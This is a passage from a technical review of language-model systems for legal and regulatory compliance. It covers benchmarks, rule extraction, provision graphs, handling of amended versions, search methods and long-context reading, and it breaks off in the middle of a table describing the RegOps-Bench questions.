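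*OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection, with 12,985 rules from 74 laws and company policies. An agent built on Grok-4.1 searched the web for cases under each rule and summarised 106,009 of them. The tested models had to classify the conduct in each case as permitted or prohibited. GLM-4.5's mean F1 score for the two answers averaged about 94 percent across the AI Act and two major privacy laws. In a separate breakdown of the AI Act, none of four other models reached 80 percent on the chapter about prohibited practices.

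These scores probably overstate the models' ability. Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, scored 88.6 percent, above both Grok-4.1 at 85.6 and the larger Qwen2.5-7B at 84.9. That would be surprising if the test required much legal reasoning. One published example, about a border-surveillance project and the AI Act's ban on certain uses of real-time biometric identification, suggests an explanation. The background summary already mentions that the project's ethical guidelines avoided the prohibited use, so a model could find the answer without applying the rule. Hu and colleagues had people check 2,220 cases, but the reviewers rated only how relevant each case was to its rule.

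### When nobody has chosen the rules

The evidence is strong enough to support using recent models for a first review, with a person checking their findings. On short, self-contained texts, the best models of 2025 came close to the median of a legal panel, and GPT-5.5 Pro identified two clauses that later mattered in disputes over bondholders' losses. But most of these tests check one requirement at a time, and questions about a contract can depend on several clauses together. In every test, someone had already chosen which law or rule to apply. Even in CompliBench, which left the most to the model, the researchers named a single law and the model chose the relevant articles from it.

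The Yes Bank bond shows how much the result can depend on which version of the rules the analyst supplies. Its terms complied with the 2013 rules but contradicted the 2015 rules. The model found the contradiction because the analyst supplied the 2015 version. With the 2013 version, presumably none of the five runs would have flagged it, and their agreement would have looked reassuring.

Even experts can disagree about which rules apply. In the study of open-source systems, all five experts classed a hiring tool as high-risk under the AI Act. For the other system, a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. A high-risk system needs documentation, testing and human oversight. Better paperwork cannot make a prohibited system lawful, so checking one against the high-risk requirements would be wasted effort.

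The research office would face the same problem if it gave a model only Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree. The model could correctly confirm that the project follows that article, but nothing in its input would prompt it to mention prior approval. Search errors also add to errors of judgment. If a search finds every necessary provision for 70 percent of questions, and the model judges correctly 90 percent of the time when it has them all, only 63 percent of its answers would be both correct and based on all the necessary provisions. Its accuracy on a test with preselected rules would still be 90 percent.

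## Preparing the rules: obligations, links and versions

A system that has to find the relevant provisions itself can only choose from what its builders have stored. They must decide in advance how to divide the documents, whether to extract the obligations, how to record references between provisions, and what to do with text that an amendment has replaced.

### Articles or paragraphs

The simplest method cuts every document into pieces of equal length. According to *LabourCrew* (2026), which describes a system for labour law, this routinely separates a rule from its proviso, the clause that limits it. In the Korean Cost-Use Standards, a cut just before the exchange-rate exception in Article 28(5) would leave a passage that looks complete but requires approval for every change to joint-research money.

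LabourCrew's parser, a program that identifies the parts of a text, follows the statute's numbering and starts a new passage only where the statute starts a new unit. It rejoins units that run across a page break. It also makes each proviso a separate passage with a compulsory link to its rule, so a system that finds one can fetch the other.

Ju and Lee store whole articles and mark the paragraphs inside them. Half of their articles have 290 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of a word), and only a small fraction exceed the 8,192 tokens that a standard search model can process at once. Storing whole articles keeps a rule and its exception together. But Article 73 contains twelve approval requirements, so a search for one of them has to match a passage that is mostly about the other eleven.

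Single paragraphs are easier to match but often make little sense alone, and many don't include the name of the law they belong to. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German law exams, added the law's name and the provision's number to the searchable text of 113,362 provisions. A reasonable compromise is to search by paragraph and then give the model the whole article, which adds little text when most articles are short.

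### Extraction with self-correction

Some systems search these passages as they stand. Others first turn each rule into a record with separate fields for the action, the conditions and the exceptions, so that software can look up, for example, every duty that has an exception. Guliani, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *De Jure*, automated this at the investment company Vanguard without any examples labelled by people. Their procedure has four steps:

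1. A program converts the document to plain text, splits it at marks such as "§" or "Article", and stores each section with its dates and a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text.
2. A language model fills in a form with the section's citation, definitions and rules. Each rule has nine fields, including conditions, exceptions, penalties and the exact source wording.
3. A second model scores the result on 19 criteria: six for the section's details, five for the definitions and eight for the rules.
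4. If the average score for any of these three parts is below 90 percent, the first model receives the criticism and tries again, up to three times. The program keeps the version with the highest score.

The procedure repairs definitions before rules, because a wrong definition would distort every rule that uses the term.

On about 50 sections of the US Investment Advisers Act, two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B (4.74 out of 5) and Qwen3-VL-8B (4.81), scored close to the commercial models Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.83) and GPT-5-mini (4.85). All four models date from 2024 or 2025. Scores were slightly lower on the privacy rule under HIPAA, the American law on health information (4.76), and on the EU AI Act (4.71). In a separate test on HIPAA with Llama, the first retry added 0.01 points, the second 0.47 and the third 0.02, so a system that stops after one retry gets almost no benefit. Nearly all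 of the gain came from better definitions.

All these scores come from the second model, and no lawyer supplied a correct version for comparison. The procedure also keeps the version that model rates highest and reports that rating, so some of the improvement comes from the selection itself. Guliani and colleagues argue that the scores must be meaningful because they fall as the laws become less regular, whereas a lenient judge would give everything high marks. But the scores for the three laws differed by at most 0.14 points, and a judge could rank the laws sensibly while missing the same kind of error in each.

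The paper's example of a successful repair contains such an error. A paragraph of the HIPAA security rules allows hospitals, insurers and their contractors to use any security measures that reasonably meet the standards. The first extraction summarised this as "Covered entities must implement security measures" and scored 55 percent. The repaired summary adds the contractors and the factors they should consider, and it scored 90 percent. It still begins with a duty to implement measures, although the source wording stored in the same record is "may use any security measures". The duty to protect the data is in the preceding paragraph, while this one lets organisations choose how to do it. The record also lists an organisation's size and costs as conditions that trigger the rule, when they are factors to weigh in choosing the measures.

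A further experiment tested whether the records help answer questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 100 HIPAA questions, once using De Jure's rules and once using rules from an earlier extraction method. A judge model preferred the answers based on De Jure in 73.8 percent of comparisons when the search returned one rule, and in 84.0 percent when it returned ten. This is fair evidence that De Jure improves on the earlier method, but the experiment did not include answers based on the original text, so it does not show whether extraction is worth doing at all.

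### A trained extractor

Guo, Wu and Yiu (*ComplianceNLP*, 2026) used the more traditional method of training a model on examples. Compliance experts labelled 8,742 sentences: 3,211 from the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 2,987 from MiFID II (the EU's law on securities markets) and 2,544 from the Basel III capital rules. Guo, Wu and Yiu used these sentences to train a version of LEGAL-BERT, a small model that classifies legal text but does not generate it.

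The extractor has three jobs. It marks 23 kinds of term, such as regulated entities, thresholds and deadlines. It also classifies each sentence as an obligation, permission, prohibition or recommendation, and links cross-references to their targets. Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,847 labelled sentences from other documents. The table gives F1 scores:

| Rules | Terms | Type of rule | Cross-references |
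|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.897 |
| MiFID II | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.853 |
| Basel III | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.812 |
| All | 0.913 | 0.927 | 0.859 |

Basel III was hardest because its references span several revisions of the accord. When given retrieved passages, GPT-4o scored 0.886 on terms and 0.905 on the type of rule, only two or three points below the specialised system. GPT-4o has since been replaced, and a current model might match the specialised system without training.

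Prompting a model is also cheap. In *DOCKET* (2026), GPT-5-mini extracted obligations, permissions, prohibitions, conditions and exceptions from proposed and final American regulations. All the model calls behind the published results, including tests of eight models, cost about $340. That weakens the case for labelling thousands of sentences to train an extractor. The case for labelling some of them as a test is much stronger, because it lets developers measure their error rate, which Guo and colleagues know and De Jure's developers do not.

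Guo and colleagues also measured how extraction errors affect the next step, in which the system looks for gaps between a bank's obligations and its internal policies. With obligations labelled by experts, the system found gaps with an F1 of 0.877. With obligations it had extracted itself, the score fell to 0.834. Of that 4.3-point drop, 2.9 points came from marking the wrong beginning or end of a term, 1.0 from failed cross-references and 0.4 from confusing types of rule.

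Even a small boundary error can change who has to do what. The Korean standards require approval for "equipment costing 30 million won or more that was not in the original plan". An extractor that stopped after "or more" would produce a rule requiring approval for all equipment at or above that price, including items the agency had already accepted in the plan.

### Links from fixed phrases

A provision graph is a network whose nodes are provisions and whose links record how they relate. Ju and Lee built theirs with a program that looks for fixed phrases, without using a language model. When an article of the Act contains "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree", for instance, the program records a delegation link. From 12 documents it produced 2,572 nodes and 3,942 links of six types:

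| Link | What it records | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | A provision's place within a larger unit | 1,730 |
| References | A citation of another provision | 881 |
| Delegates to | A higher rule that leaves details to a lower one | 557 |
| Specifies | The same relation, from the lower rule to the higher | 557 |
| Requires form | An article that requires a particular form | 142 |
| Defines | A term and the article that defines it | 75 |

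The graph distinguishes these types of link, so a later search can follow delegations and citations while ignoring links that only connect a paragraph to its own article.

Building the graph took no model calls, whereas three other methods that Ju and Lee ran on the same documents needed between 718 and 2,329. The saving is small at current prices. The greater advantage is that the same text always produces the same links. Staff can rerun the program on the new text after an amendment, and if they find a mistake in a pattern, they can correct it everywhere at once.

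The method depends on drafters using the same phrases every time. Korean legislation is formulaic enough for this, but Ju and Lee expect difficulty in other languages and in legal systems that rely heavily on court decisions. For those cases, they suggest combining patterns with a language model.

ComplianceNLP gives an idea of how many links are missed when drafting is less regular. It combines text patterns with a trained model to build a graph of 12,847 SEC, MiFID II and Basel III provisions. An expert reviewed 500 links and judged 94.7 percent of them correct. Two experts also listed every cross-reference in 150 provisions, and the graph contained about 87.3 percent of the ones they listed. References without a citation, such as "consistent with the provisions governing capital requirements", accounted for 68 percent of the missing links. Fixed patterns can't match these phrases because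 they contain no article number.

Patterns would also copy a drafter's mistake. If an article pointed to item 7 of a list instead of item 8, a graph that links individual items would lead to the wrong rule. A graph that links whole articles would be unaffected, since both items are in the same article. Paragraph numbers can be wrong in test data too. Ju and Lee audited the reference answers for their test questions, found that 38 percent of the items had paragraph numbers from a different article, and corrected them. Such errors are a good reason to link articles first and add finer links only after checking them.

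### Which version applies

An amendment often consists only of instructions, such as "in paragraph 1, replace 'one' with 'two'", which must be merged into the old text to produce a consolidated version. Language models have not been reliable at this. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which they got exactly the right result for 50 percent of single amendments and 21 percent of chains of amendments. Official consolidated texts are safer where they exist. Germany has no authoritative, machine-readable collection of past versions, so Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) had to use a private website in *Asking For An Old Friend*.

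A compliance system needs past versions of the rules as well as the current one, because the law in force at the time of the events usually governs them. In one of Prior and colleagues' questions, it is February 2025 and a German tenant objects by email to the termination of a lease. The objection is valid, but before 1 January 2025 the tenant would have had to send a signed letter. In another, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful then, but would have been lawful after a rule change that August.

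Prior and colleagues wrote 312 such questions with the help of a model and had experts validate them. They tested five models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without access to the law, the models did badly on amendments made after their training. Web search gave uneven results and tended to return the current law even when an older version applied. The most effective remedy was to extract the date of the events from the question and search only the versions in force on that date.

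To make this possible, each stored version needs a start date and an end date. The collection behind *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) has such dates for Chinese criminal and procedural law across 13 amendment versions from 2000 to 2025. *An Ontology-Driven Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (2025) proposes storing each provision as a single node with its dated texts attached. The opening of Article 6 of Brazil's constitution, for example, has four such texts, the original and three later versions. Other provisions can keep pointing to Article 6, and the system uses the date of the case to select the text.

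A date filter cannot settle every case. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that a newer provision may sometimes apply to earlier events, for example to fill a gap in the old law. A rule can also take effect on one date and enter the official record on another, and *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) recommends storing both. An auditor may need the record date to know what staff could have read when they made a decision.

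The EU AI Act shows why extracted rules need maintenance. De Jure extracted its rules from the 2024 text, but according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later. De Jure's fingerprints could reduce the work of updating the rules, because a section gets a new fingerprint when its wording changes and only those sections need another extraction. *NitiBench+* (2026) uses a similar comparison to find Thai provisions that have changed since a court applied them.

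### Tracing amendments in Vietnamese health rules

In *ViHERMES*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) built a test for Vietnamese health regulations, which ministries often amend through separate documents. They divided the regulations into articles and clauses, grouped passages with similar meanings and selected the most typical ones. They then gave a language model up to five passages, each from a different document, and had it write a question whose answer needed all of them. An amendment, a definition or a further step in a procedure might link the passages. They checked the structure of the results and had annotators review doubtful cases. The test set contains 1,560 questions, 312 for each number of passages from one to five.

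Their own system finds links through fixed phrases such as "sửa đổi Điều X" ("amends Article X"). If the linked document is missing from the collection, the system creates a placeholder and fills it in when the document is added. To answer a question, it follows links for amendments, replacements and supplements to the end of the chain and gives priority to the provision there.

All the methods in the table used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write the answers. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The judge's score comes from GPT-4o, and recall counts only the first five results. HippoRAG 2 is a general-purpose method that also searches a graph.

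| Method | F1 | Judge's score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Search by keywords and meaning | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ViHERMES system | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| The same with ordinary search instead of the graph | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| The same without the step that interprets the question | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The system is clearly better than plain search, but most of its lead does not come from tracing amendments. Replacing the graph search with ordinary search lowered recall by only five points, while removing the step that interprets the question lowered it by 23.

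The test is also a weak measure of how well a system traces amendments. Nguyen and colleagues chose passages with similar meanings, but two passages on the same subject need not amend each other. Their published example combines rules on prices, quality standards and licences, and its answer does not depend on an amendment. They give no separate score for questions whose answers do depend on one, so a system could score well overall and still rely on text that an amendment has replaced.

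Following a chain to its end can give the wrong text. The phrase "amends Article X" appears in the newer document and refers to the older one. The published formula follows outgoing links, so it reaches the newest text only if the graph stores each link from old to new. Even the newest text may not be the version that applied to a past event, and Nguyen and colleagues list better handling of validity dates as future work.

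A system may need to find both an amendment and the rule it amends. *Structure and Lineage Evidence for Vietnamese Statutory Article Retrieval on DRiLL* (Nguyen et al., 2026) gives the example of applications for a district award for rural industrial products. A 2014 circular lists the documents to submit and requires one set. A 2018 amendment requires two sets and an electronic copy. A system that finds only the circular gives the old number, and one that finds only the amendment cannot list the documents. The paper's method found the amendment in four of five runs. On a different question, it missed an amendment in two of five runs, while a simpler method found it every time.

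### From a preparation error to a wrong answer

Such errors also occurred during a four-month trial of ComplianceNLP at a financial institution. Staff found 47 gaps that the system had missed, and 23 of them involved chains of Basel III amendments.

Suppose the Korean ministry lowered the approval threshold for unplanned equipment from 30 million to 20 million won, and the preparation program missed the amendment because its wording was unfamiliar. A university then asks about an instrument that costs 25 million won. The search finds the old article, the model reports its threshold accurately, and the university buys the instrument without the approval it now needs. Losing a proviso in preparation can also make the answer wrong. Without the exchange-rate exception, the model will tell a team to get approval that it does not need.

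A reviewer may not notice either mistake. If the citation opens the system's stored copy, the answer will match its source, and an automatic check against that copy will also pass. To catch the old threshold, the system has to compare its copy with the official text regularly, which it can do by fingerprint. The lost proviso is harder to detect because the official text has not changed. Someone has to read a sample of the stored passages next to the original document, including where one passage ends and the next begins.

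## Finding provisions by text search, repeated search or reading everything

Even when every stored provision is complete and current, a system has to pick out the few that govern a question. It can search the text once, let the model search again based on what it has found, or give the model every provision. None of these methods needs recorded links between provisions.

### Matching words and matching meaning

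The usual formula for matching words is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. It gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question. Rare words earn more points than common ones, repeating a word adds less each time, and a correction for length keeps long passages from ranking higher just because they contain more words. BM25 is fast and good at matching exact terms such as rule numbers. But it can miss an article on foreign partners when the question is about "our lab in Germany", because the two share almost no words.

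Embedding search tries to match passages to a question by meaning. A model turns each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question, and the program returns the passages with the closest lists. This can match "German lab" with "foreign partner", but one list has to represent the whole passage, so a few words that change who must follow the rule may hardly affect the numbers.

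Many systems combine the two by adding the scores or merging the rankings. Some then apply a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates.

### Training a search model on the Abu Dhabi rulebooks

Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much training improves embedding search. They used ObliQA, a set of questions about the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own regulations. The 40 rulebooks contain 13,705 passages. The starting point was LegalBERT, the small model of legal text from 2020 that ComplianceNLP also builds on. It knows legal vocabulary, but its original training did not teach it to match questions with answers. The training had two stages, and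 a third step added word matching:

1. In entailment tuning, a program rewrites each question as a statement, so that a "who" question becomes a claim about the responsible party. The model sees the passage that answers the question, followed by the statement with about 80 percent of its words hidden, and learns to fill them in. With so few words left, it has to rely on the passage.
2. In contrastive tuning, the model receives 16 questions and their passages at a time. It learns to place each question close to its own passage and far from the other 15.
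3. The program scales the embedding and BM25 scores to a maximum of 1 and combines them, with a weight of 80 percent on the embedding score.

The table shows Recall@10, which is recall within the first ten results. Deußer and colleagues repeated the procedure on questions about Australian case law.

| Method | Abu Dhabi rulebooks | Australian case law |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBERT without further training | 0.256 | 0.190 |
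| After entailment tuning | 0.495 | 0.726 |
| After contrastive tuning | 0.732 | 0.911 |
| With BM25 added | 0.774 | 0.923 |
| BM25 alone | 0.678 | |
| E5-large-v2, the best general embedding model tested | 0.758 | |

Australian questions usually name a case and can be answered from one passage, so the first stage, learning which passage supports a claim, was nearly enough. The Abu Dhabi questions tend to ask what a class of firms must do, and several similar provisions are relevant to the answer. For these questions, learning to tell similar passages apart helped about as much as the first stage.

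Rulebooks contain many provisions with nearly identical wording but different scope. When Deußer and colleagues checked for duplicate questions, a similarity test flagged 139 pairs that turned out to concern separate obligations. Liquidity stress tests, for example, appear under several rules. The two Korean caps on staff bonuses also differ in scope. A company needs Article 69 of the Cost-Use Standards, but Article 43, which covers government-funded institutes, may match its question almost as closely.

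It is difficult to train a model to reject passages that merely resemble the right answer. Deußer and colleagues used such passages as examples of wrong answers, and recall fell. They explain that a similar passage is often a second correct answer. Similarity alone therefore cannot show whether a near-duplicate is irrelevant or one of the provisions that apply.

Text search may also return a similar passage from the wrong document. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) measures how often this happens in collections of similarly structured legal texts. Adding a short summary of the source document to each passage greatly reduced these errors.

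The training helped LegalBERT a great deal, but the case for such specialised training is weaker than it looks from the table. Without BM25, the trained model still did worse than E5-large-v2, a general model from 2023. The comparison does not include E5 combined with BM25, which might have done as well or better. Deußer and colleagues also chose how long to run the contrastive training using the same validation questions on which they report results, which slightly favours their system. The trained LegalBERT's clearest advantage is its smaller size. It has about a third of E5's parameters, and a firm can run it on its own hardware.

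The ObliQA scores are also weak evidence of how well search handles questions that need several provisions. To keep the training data from revealing the answers, Deußer and colleagues put each document entirely in the training, validation or test group. They kept a question that needs several passages only if all of them were in the same group, which removed 989 question-passage pairs. The 3,191 validation questions have 3,733 such pairs, or about 1.2 per question. A recall of 0.774 therefore mostly measures how often the search finds a single passage.

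### When the answer needs several provisions

The Korean research questions need 3.65 articles on average, and search does much worse on them. Ju and Lee report a Recall@10 of 0.348 for BM25 and 0.559 for a small embedding model from 2025, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. A reranker raised that to 0.579. The first ten results contained every governing article for 25.5 percent of questions with BM25, 38.5 percent with the embedding model and 39.0 percent with the reranker added.

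The results for embedding search without the reranker depend heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Articles needed, on average | Recall@10 | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | 1.3 | 0.865 | 85.4% |
| A condition or a second article | 2.2 | 0.640 | 48.1% |
| Several documents or many articles | 5.7 | 0.352 | 13.3% |
| A condition combined with several documents, institutions or sanctions | 6.1 | 0.350 | 5.3% |

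These figures may somewhat understate how well the searches performed. A language model wrote 175 of the 231 questions. Four practitioners reviewed a sample, and for a quarter of the generated questions in it, at least two agreed that the reference set included unnecessary articles. A search that missed only those articles would still be counted as incomplete. But unnecessary articles can hardly explain a drop from 85 to 5 percent.

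On 100 questions about the American HIPAA rules, BM25 reached a recall of 0.94 and embedding search 0.90. A supplier who tested a product only on rules like these could honestly report that search was nearly solved.

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested search over 4,467 passages from 131 statutes and regulations, using 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. BM25 had a Recall@10 of 0.234, while the embedding models Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3 reached 0.487 and 0.538. Their recall fell to 0.451 and 0.498 when each model's rankings were merged with BM25's, although adding BM25 had helped on the Abu Dhabi rulebooks.

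The origin of the questions probably explains much of the difference. The ObliQA questions were generated from the passages that answer them, so they share more vocabulary with those passages, and Deußer and colleagues gave BM25 a weight of only 20 percent. The people who wrote to the fire agency used their own words. A compliance department deciding whether to combine the two methods should therefore test them on questions its staff have asked.

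One of the fire questions was whether an open corridor counts towards the floor area when deciding if a storey is "windowless", a status that requires extra fire equipment. The definition of "windowless" is in the decree on fire-fighting systems and closely resembles the question. The method for measuring floor area is in a decree under the Building Act, which has no obvious connection with fires.

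*GPBam*, the test based on German law exams, has the largest sets of governing provisions. The exams' model solutions cite 52 provisions on average, while the case descriptions cite only four. Depending on the search method, the first ten results contained between 3.5 and 9.6 percent of the needed provisions, and the first fifty between 8.5 and 23.9 percent. Ten results could contain at most about a fifth of 52 provisions.

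Better search improved the essays surprisingly little. Across seven models, no search method raised the average score by more than 4.1 points out of 100, and three models showed no significant gain. Even supplying 91 percent of the cited provisions added only two to six points. Models that could reproduce more statutory text without search also tended to write better essays, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across 32 models. For well-known German law, a strong model may therefore be able to produce much of what a search would find. This is much less likely for an obscure ministerial notice or a recent amendment. In either case, a compliance officer needs the text of the provision to check the answer.

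### Searching, reading and searching again

An agent is a language model that can use tools and choose its next step based on the results. With a search tool, it can read what it has found and then search for what is missing. For the university's German project, the first search might find Article 28 of the Cost-Use Standards, which requires prior approval. The agent could then search for the approval procedure and find Article 74, which a search using the original question would easily miss.

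The benefit comes from reading the results of one search before writing the next. Ju and Lee also tested a method that splits the question into smaller ones and searches for each. Its recall was 0.508, compared with 0.559 for ordinary embedding search. The model writes the smaller questions before retrieving any rules, so it can draw only on the wording of the original question and its own guesses.

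*From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, uses to search the thousands of pages it files with its regulator to justify its prices. The company's first system searched once and gave the model 15,000 to 25,000 tokens of text. If the right passage was not in that text, the model had no way to find it. The newer agent retrieves about five passages at a time, can limit a search to one year or exhibit, and opens a full document only when the passages suggest that it is worth the time.

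The logs record 67 searches and seven full-document reads. The company counted all six sampled runs on these filings as successful, and the observed runs took between 25 seconds and almost four minutes. But de Costa and colleagues do not define success and did not run the old system on the same questions. They write that complex tasks typically take 10 to 20 minutes, so the sample probably contained only easier ones.

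*LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides more controlled evidence. Its agent can search 55,347 Chinese provisions as well as court cases, and it checks every result before using it. For these checks, the same model is given a second prompt and looks up the official text of a cited article, tests whether the article fits the facts, and checks the procedure. The agent saves results that pass to a memory for later use.

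Yang and colleagues illustrate the need for these checks with a question about whether someone can reclaim child support after learning that the child is not theirs. Without the checks, a model cited Article 985 of the Civil Code because its wording on unjust enrichment matched the question, but the applicable provision was Article 122. The answer was yes under either article, so a test that scored only the conclusion would have missed the error.

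They tested the agent in 508 simulated situations, ranging from consultations to trials. All the methods in the table use Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, and all but the first have the same search tools. ReAct alternates between reasoning and searching, and Search-o1 searches when its reasoning reaches something uncertain. Scores are out of 100.

| Method | Legal consultation | Provisions cited, civil trials | Provisions cited, criminal trials | Format of complaints | Format of defences |
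|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 47.4 | 17.3 | 33.9 | 71.4 | 30.8 |
| ReAct | 46.8 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Search-o1 | 48.4 | 21.2 | 39.5 | 53.3 | 42.7 |
| LawThinker | 52.4 | 23.2 | 40.4 | 87.7 | 81.4 |

Yang and colleagues report that LawThinker improves on the model without search by 24 percent overall. Much of that improvement comes from formatting legal documents correctly, which has little to do with finding the law. On the provisions cited in trials, LawThinker gained about six points, and Search-o1 gained most of that without LawThinker's extra checks. These results support repeated search, but the gain is modest and the scores are still low.

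An agent's results also depend on what it can search. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* trained a small agent with 7 billion parameters to search Chinese law. The agent averaged 55.9 on seven legal tasks, compared with 39.2 for the best general research agent and 50.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model from 2025. Much of its lead came from reciting articles of law, which it could look up in a statute database while the others relied on memory or the web. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher on tests outside the agent's training, 66.4 to 63.7. A firm may therefore gain more from giving an ordinary model a good database than from training a specialized agent.

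### What repeated search costs

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compared agents with a fixed search procedure on general tasks. The agents used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens, and took 1.5 times as long. *AgenticRAG* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, on two sets of questions outside the law. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult search problems, the agent used 52,300 tokens per question, 2.6 times as many as a single search, and recall for the top result alone rose from 0.08 to 0.50. On financial filings, it used 114,800 tokens per question, 7.8 times as many, and answered 92 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 94 percent when the model received the right evidence directly.

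Using an agent to search repeatedly for every question can be wasteful. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that chooses between no search (0.35 seconds per question), one search (3.08 seconds) and repeated search (27.18 seconds). Forcing repeated search on questions that needed only one search took nine times as long and lowered F1 by 3.7 points. In compliance, the wording of a question often does not show how many provisions govern it, so it may be better to search once and let the model decide from the retrieved articles whether to continue.

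Deciding when to stop searching is harder in compliance than in the tests used to evaluate most agents. The survey notes that developers evaluate these systems almost entirely on general-knowledge questions, which usually have one short answer. An agent can stop when it finds that answer. When it has to find a whole governing set, it may not notice that a provision is missing. For example, an agent that has found the approval rule for the German project could reasonably stop and never look for the decree's requirements on accounts and evidence.

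### Giving the model all the rules

The 718 articles in Ju and Lee's collection contain about 478,000 tokens, so a model that accepts a million tokens can receive all of them with every question, which removes the risk of missing an article in a search. Larger bodies of law do not fit. The German collection behind *GPBam* has 113,362 provisions, which would come to more than 11 million tokens even at 100 tokens each. According to *CRAwLeR* (2026), researchers have tested long-context models as search tools only on fairly small inputs.

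A model can still overlook text that is in its prompt. *Beyond the Haystack* (Srikumar, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on American court opinions published after the models were trained. The models had to say whether the court affirmed or reversed the earlier decision, and whether the opinion mentioned a certain author or contained a certain citation. Half of the citations were fakes with two digits swapped. The study also repeated the tests with each opinion's text in random order. This imitates the popular "needle in a haystack" test, which hides a sentence in unrelated text.

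| Model | Normal text | Shuffled text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.868 | 0.961 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.810 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.893 |
| GPT-4o | 0.723 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.658 | 0.806 |

Without the opinions, the models scored about 0.5, which is what guessing would score. All five models found facts more reliably in shuffled text than in normal text, so a good needle-in-a-haystack score overstates how well a model finds details in a real legal document. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, errors also rose 3.1 times faster with length in normal text than in shuffled text. A fact's position in the document made little difference.

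These models are old, so their scores do not show what a current model would miss. The tasks were also much easier than a compliance question, because each was about one named item in one opinion. A model that reads the Korean rules must find several provisions without knowing how many there are. Some may be very short, such as the exchange-rate exception, and *Hidden in the Haystack* (2025) found that models have more trouble finding shorter passages.

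The best evidence from a recent model concerns contracts. *Inject or Navigate?* (Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues, 2026) compared search with reading everything, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six documents totalling about 163,000 tokens. A judge model compared the answers with a verified reference and rated the two methods equal on 16 of 18 questions, though an equal rating can also mean that both answers were equally wrong. The search version used 17.3 times fewer input tokens. The researchers work for Syntheia, which sells an index of legal documents, so they have an interest in the result.

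Reading everything was rated better on the other two questions, which both depended on several cross-referenced clauses. Two questions are very few, but search also does worst on this kind of question in the Korean rules, so reading everything may help most on the questions where compliance staff most need help. Syntheia's other method gave the model a compact index with summaries and cross-references and let it choose which sections to open. The judge rated this method equal to full reading on all 18 questions, and it cost 25 percent less.

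Providers charge much less for recently processed text that they have kept in a cache. Hany and colleagues calculate that, with this discount, reading everything is cheaper than search only if the collection is less than about ten times as long as the passages a search would return. By that rule, reading the Korean collection costs about as much as 48,000 tokens of new text, or about 72 articles of average length. A single search that returns ten articles is far cheaper. But the agents in *AgenticRAG* used between 52,300 and 114,800 tokens per question, so for a collection of this size, reading everything may cost no more than repeated search. The discount lasts only while questions arrive in quick succession, so it suits a busy help desk better than an office with one question a day.

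As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test in which a current frontier model searches multi-tier regulation repeatedly or reads all of it. Ju and Lee tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model from early 2026, but gave it only ten retrieved articles per question. Cost is not a serious obstacle to testing either approach. Giving a model the whole Korean collection for each of the 231 questions would take about 110 million input tokens. Hany and colleagues paid $1.88 for 3.2 million tokens with caching in one run, and at that rate the experiment would cost about $65.

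## Following citations from one document to the next

Paragraph 5 of Article 28 of the Cost-Use Standards refers to Article 73. A text search that finds Article 28 won't follow that reference unless a model happens to read it and search again. A provision graph stores such references as links, which a program can follow even when the two articles share hardly any words. In May 2026 Ju and Lee presented RefWalk, a program that does this, and tested it on RegOps-Bench, their set of 231 questions about the Korean research rules.

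### The questions and their governing sets

RegOps-Bench draws on 12 documents. Seven govern publicly funded research, including the five from the Innovation Act down to the manual. Two contain rules on value-added tax, which come up in questions about what a project may pay for. The remaining three belong to the Science and Technology Basic Act. They use much of the same vocabulary but don't apply to the questions, so retrieving them is an error.

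Of the questions, 56 come word for word from the official list of the Institute of Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation, a Korean funding agency. Gemini 3 Flash, a model from 2025, wrote the other 175. It received an official question with the governing articles and had to write a new one in the voice of someone at a research institution, with added complications such as a particular role or a deadline. A program then gave each question the highest level whose conditions it met:

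| Level | Conditions | Questions | Articles needed, on average | Sets that cross documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | One reference and no condition | 48 | 1.3 | 0% |
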